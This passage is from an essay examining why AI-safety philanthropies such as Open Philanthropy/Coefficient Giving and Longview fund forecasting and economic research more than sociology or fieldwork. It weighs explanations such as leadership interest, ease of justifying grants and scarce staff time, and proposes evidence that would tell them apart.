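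A clearer example of economics informing a funder's choices comes from outside AI. Coefficient Giving published a model in *What Is Progress Worth?* with an interactive calculator that converts a policy's effect on growth into social value. A grantmaker could use the result to compare two growth policies. Davidson's takeoff estimates don't provide a similarly direct way to value an AI grant.

### Karnofsky and the grantmakers

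Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that she had worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years before making her first grant. She attributed the in-house research on timelines and takeoff speed largely to Karnofsky, who wanted to understand the subject deeply himself. She thought that under different leaders the organization would probably have paid an outside group, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, to do this work. She also said that leadership's demand for the research fell somewhat after Karnofsky left in 2023.

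This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it comes from someone who did the research and names the person who wanted it. But it concerns staff research. One person's curiosity can't explain why grants to outside groups that measure trends and make forecasts continued after Karnofsky left, or why Epoch's latest renewal is by far the largest.

The grantmakers' formal training explains the money even less. Emily Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving lists a doctorate in economics from Oxford, but her undergraduate degree is in international political economy, one of the neglected fields. She took over the AI work in 2025, after Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Epoch, Thompson's lab and the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra studied electrical engineering and computer science.

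The short-timelines team's academic backgrounds are just as mixed. Its leader studied Earth systems, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Claire Zabel*. The profiles *Max Daniel* and *Moritz von Knebel*, also from Coefficient Giving, list master's degrees in mathematics and in political science, philosophy and education. Five people are too few to represent the whole staff, and a shared background in effective altruism may matter more than their degrees. Daniel had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Zabel at GiveWell.

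### What a grantmaker can defend

Some effective altruists argue that funders favor work that applicants can specify in advance. A funder who has to justify a grant before making it will tend to pass over work whose value becomes clear only as it proceeds, without judging that work to be worse. An ethnographer, for example, can say which office she will observe but not what she will find there.

Grantmakers do face this pressure. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* tells people considering the job that they will have to write clearly enough for funders and senior colleagues to decide whether to approve their grants. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is stricter, requiring a "legible theory of change" and a public case that appeals to many kinds of donors.

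Coefficient Giving's grants fit the argument less well. According to Cotra, decisions about technical grants from 2015 to 2022 mostly depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She had avoided working on those grants partly because nobody had spelled out how each line of research would prevent a catastrophe. Most of Epoch's early money was general support, with no specified result. In 2026, 12 days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, a leading mathematician, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

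Muehlhauser's account of how his team chose grants also points to individual judgment. He ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy grants, and in *lukeprog's quick takes* he wrote that staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never decided by majority vote. Under such a system, a grant needs a confident advocate more than it needs every colleague's approval. An applicant whose field no grantmaker knows is at a disadvantage either way.

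Ease of justification may have mattered most when Cotra took charge of technical grants in late 2023. She wanted to be able to answer detailed criticism of what she funded, so she wrote an unusually narrow call for scored tests of AI agents and made $25 million in grants through it. The companion call, which accepted surveys and interviews, led to only $2 million to $3 million in grants. However, she also wanted early evidence of how capable agents were becoming, so the agent-test grants also support the decision-need explanation.

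Public criticism doesn't clearly give funders a reason to prefer quantitative work. Cotra said that hostile scrutiny had made the organization more cautious because so many projects depended on it. That caution might lead a funder toward methods with a scientific reputation, but numbers can also make work easier to attack. Yudkowsky could criticize Cotra's forecast so effectively because it gave a date.

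### Missing applicants and scarce staff

Muehlhauser's reply to critics who said his organization neglected right-of-center AI policy groups is the clearest statement that good applicants are scarce. He said that his team had searched for years and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but that few projects looked promising enough. He acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some of this advocacy, but said other donors would pay.

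The reply is about political advocacy, and sociologists may be easier or harder to find than advocates. It is also less convincing now that Coefficient Giving sees creating missing organizations as part of its job. The funder recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the two researchers who argued in 2019 that AI safety needed social scientists. A funder that can start an organization on that scale could presumably start a small fieldwork institute, so a lack of applicants would explain the early years better than the present.

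Oehlsen names staff time as the main limit on the organization's impact, and this may explain more of the funding pattern than any difference between disciplines. The $68 million for Epoch would pay for about 227 studies of $300,000, the size of the study that one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had to abandon. Two grantmakers recommended the renewal, and investigating 227 separate proposals would take them far longer, even with faster procedures.

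Scarce staff time also explains why university economists have received so little. They received about as much as researchers doing surveys and interviews, which would be surprising if donors simply preferred economics. The big grants went to established organizations that could use millions of dollars. A few such organizations near the AI safety community work on economics, but donors have backed none in anthropology.

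### Convictions formed before the research

Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz began with "no preconceived notions" about where to give. But Karnofsky had formed his view of when AI might arrive by 2016, before the major growth reports. Cotra says people who expect AI to greatly accelerate science and industry are much more likely to worry about catastrophe. An AI risk donor is therefore likely to find explosive growth a natural subject to study, while someone who expects AI to spread slowly may see little reason to fund it.

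The convictions seem to have influenced which questions got funded more than what the answers were. Open Philanthropy published forecasts that Yudkowsky thought far too slow, and it asked sceptical economists to review Davidson's work. One former grantee, replying to Yudkowsky, recalled that an Open Philanthropy employee had refused to give an opinion when asked, for fear that grantees would adapt their views to the funder's. That is a reasonable precaution, but researchers can still see which subjects get funded.

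### Grants that yield no numbers

Donors have also paid for legal research, policy work and research on power, most of which yields no dated forecast. Some of this fits easily with decision need, because a forecast helps a donor decide what to do, which may be to pay for drafting a law. When Muehlhauser listed concrete progress on the worst AI risks, he named government safety institutes, a draft European code of practice, company safety policies and export controls on chips. He credited dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view.

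Research on power is a harder case because it informs donors' choices much as a growth model does. A donor who reads Forethought's coup report may decide to fund audits for hidden loyalties without a forecast of when the first coup might happen. EA Funds ranks governance after artificial general intelligence above forecasting in its new fund. Donors can evidently use research that doesn't produce numbers. The need to make decisions may explain why they fund research about the future, but not why so much of that research consists of trends and forecasts.

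### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A count of rejected applications by discipline would be the most useful evidence. If sociologists seldom applied, the supply explanation would be more likely, and if they applied often and were rejected, the cause would lie with the funders. Even a small count could help. If a fifth of all applications succeed, five sociologists would all be rejected by chance about a third of the time, but 14 would all be rejected less than 5 percent of the time.

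Cotra said Open Philanthropy once planned to publish the grants it declined and its reasons, but gave up the idea. Publishing only totals by field would not embarrass anyone and would answer much of the question.

Grant write-ups could help test whether decision need explains the funding. Besides recording probabilities for their grants, Coefficient Giving's staff could name, for each research grant, a decision it might change and the result that would change it. For a compute study, they might write that the team would move $20 million from training to emergency planning if growth stayed above a certain rate. If most write-ups for forecasting grants named no such decision, the donors' main argument for those grants would look much weaker.

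Longview could help test whether funders favor work that is easy to justify, because it runs one fund that requires a public case for its grants and another for large donors. If the public fund supported proportionally more forecasting and less fieldwork, the requirement would be a likely cause, though the funds' different sizes would complicate the comparison. Coefficient Giving has changed its rules so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. If the need to justify grants had been holding back unusual research, more of it should appear in the grants from 2026 onward.

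Donors could also make fieldwork easier to defend in advance. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes asking forecasters whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor will take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on a project's work. The question applies equally to an ethnography of a company's safety team and to a growth model, since either could lead a regulator to rewrite its reporting rules.
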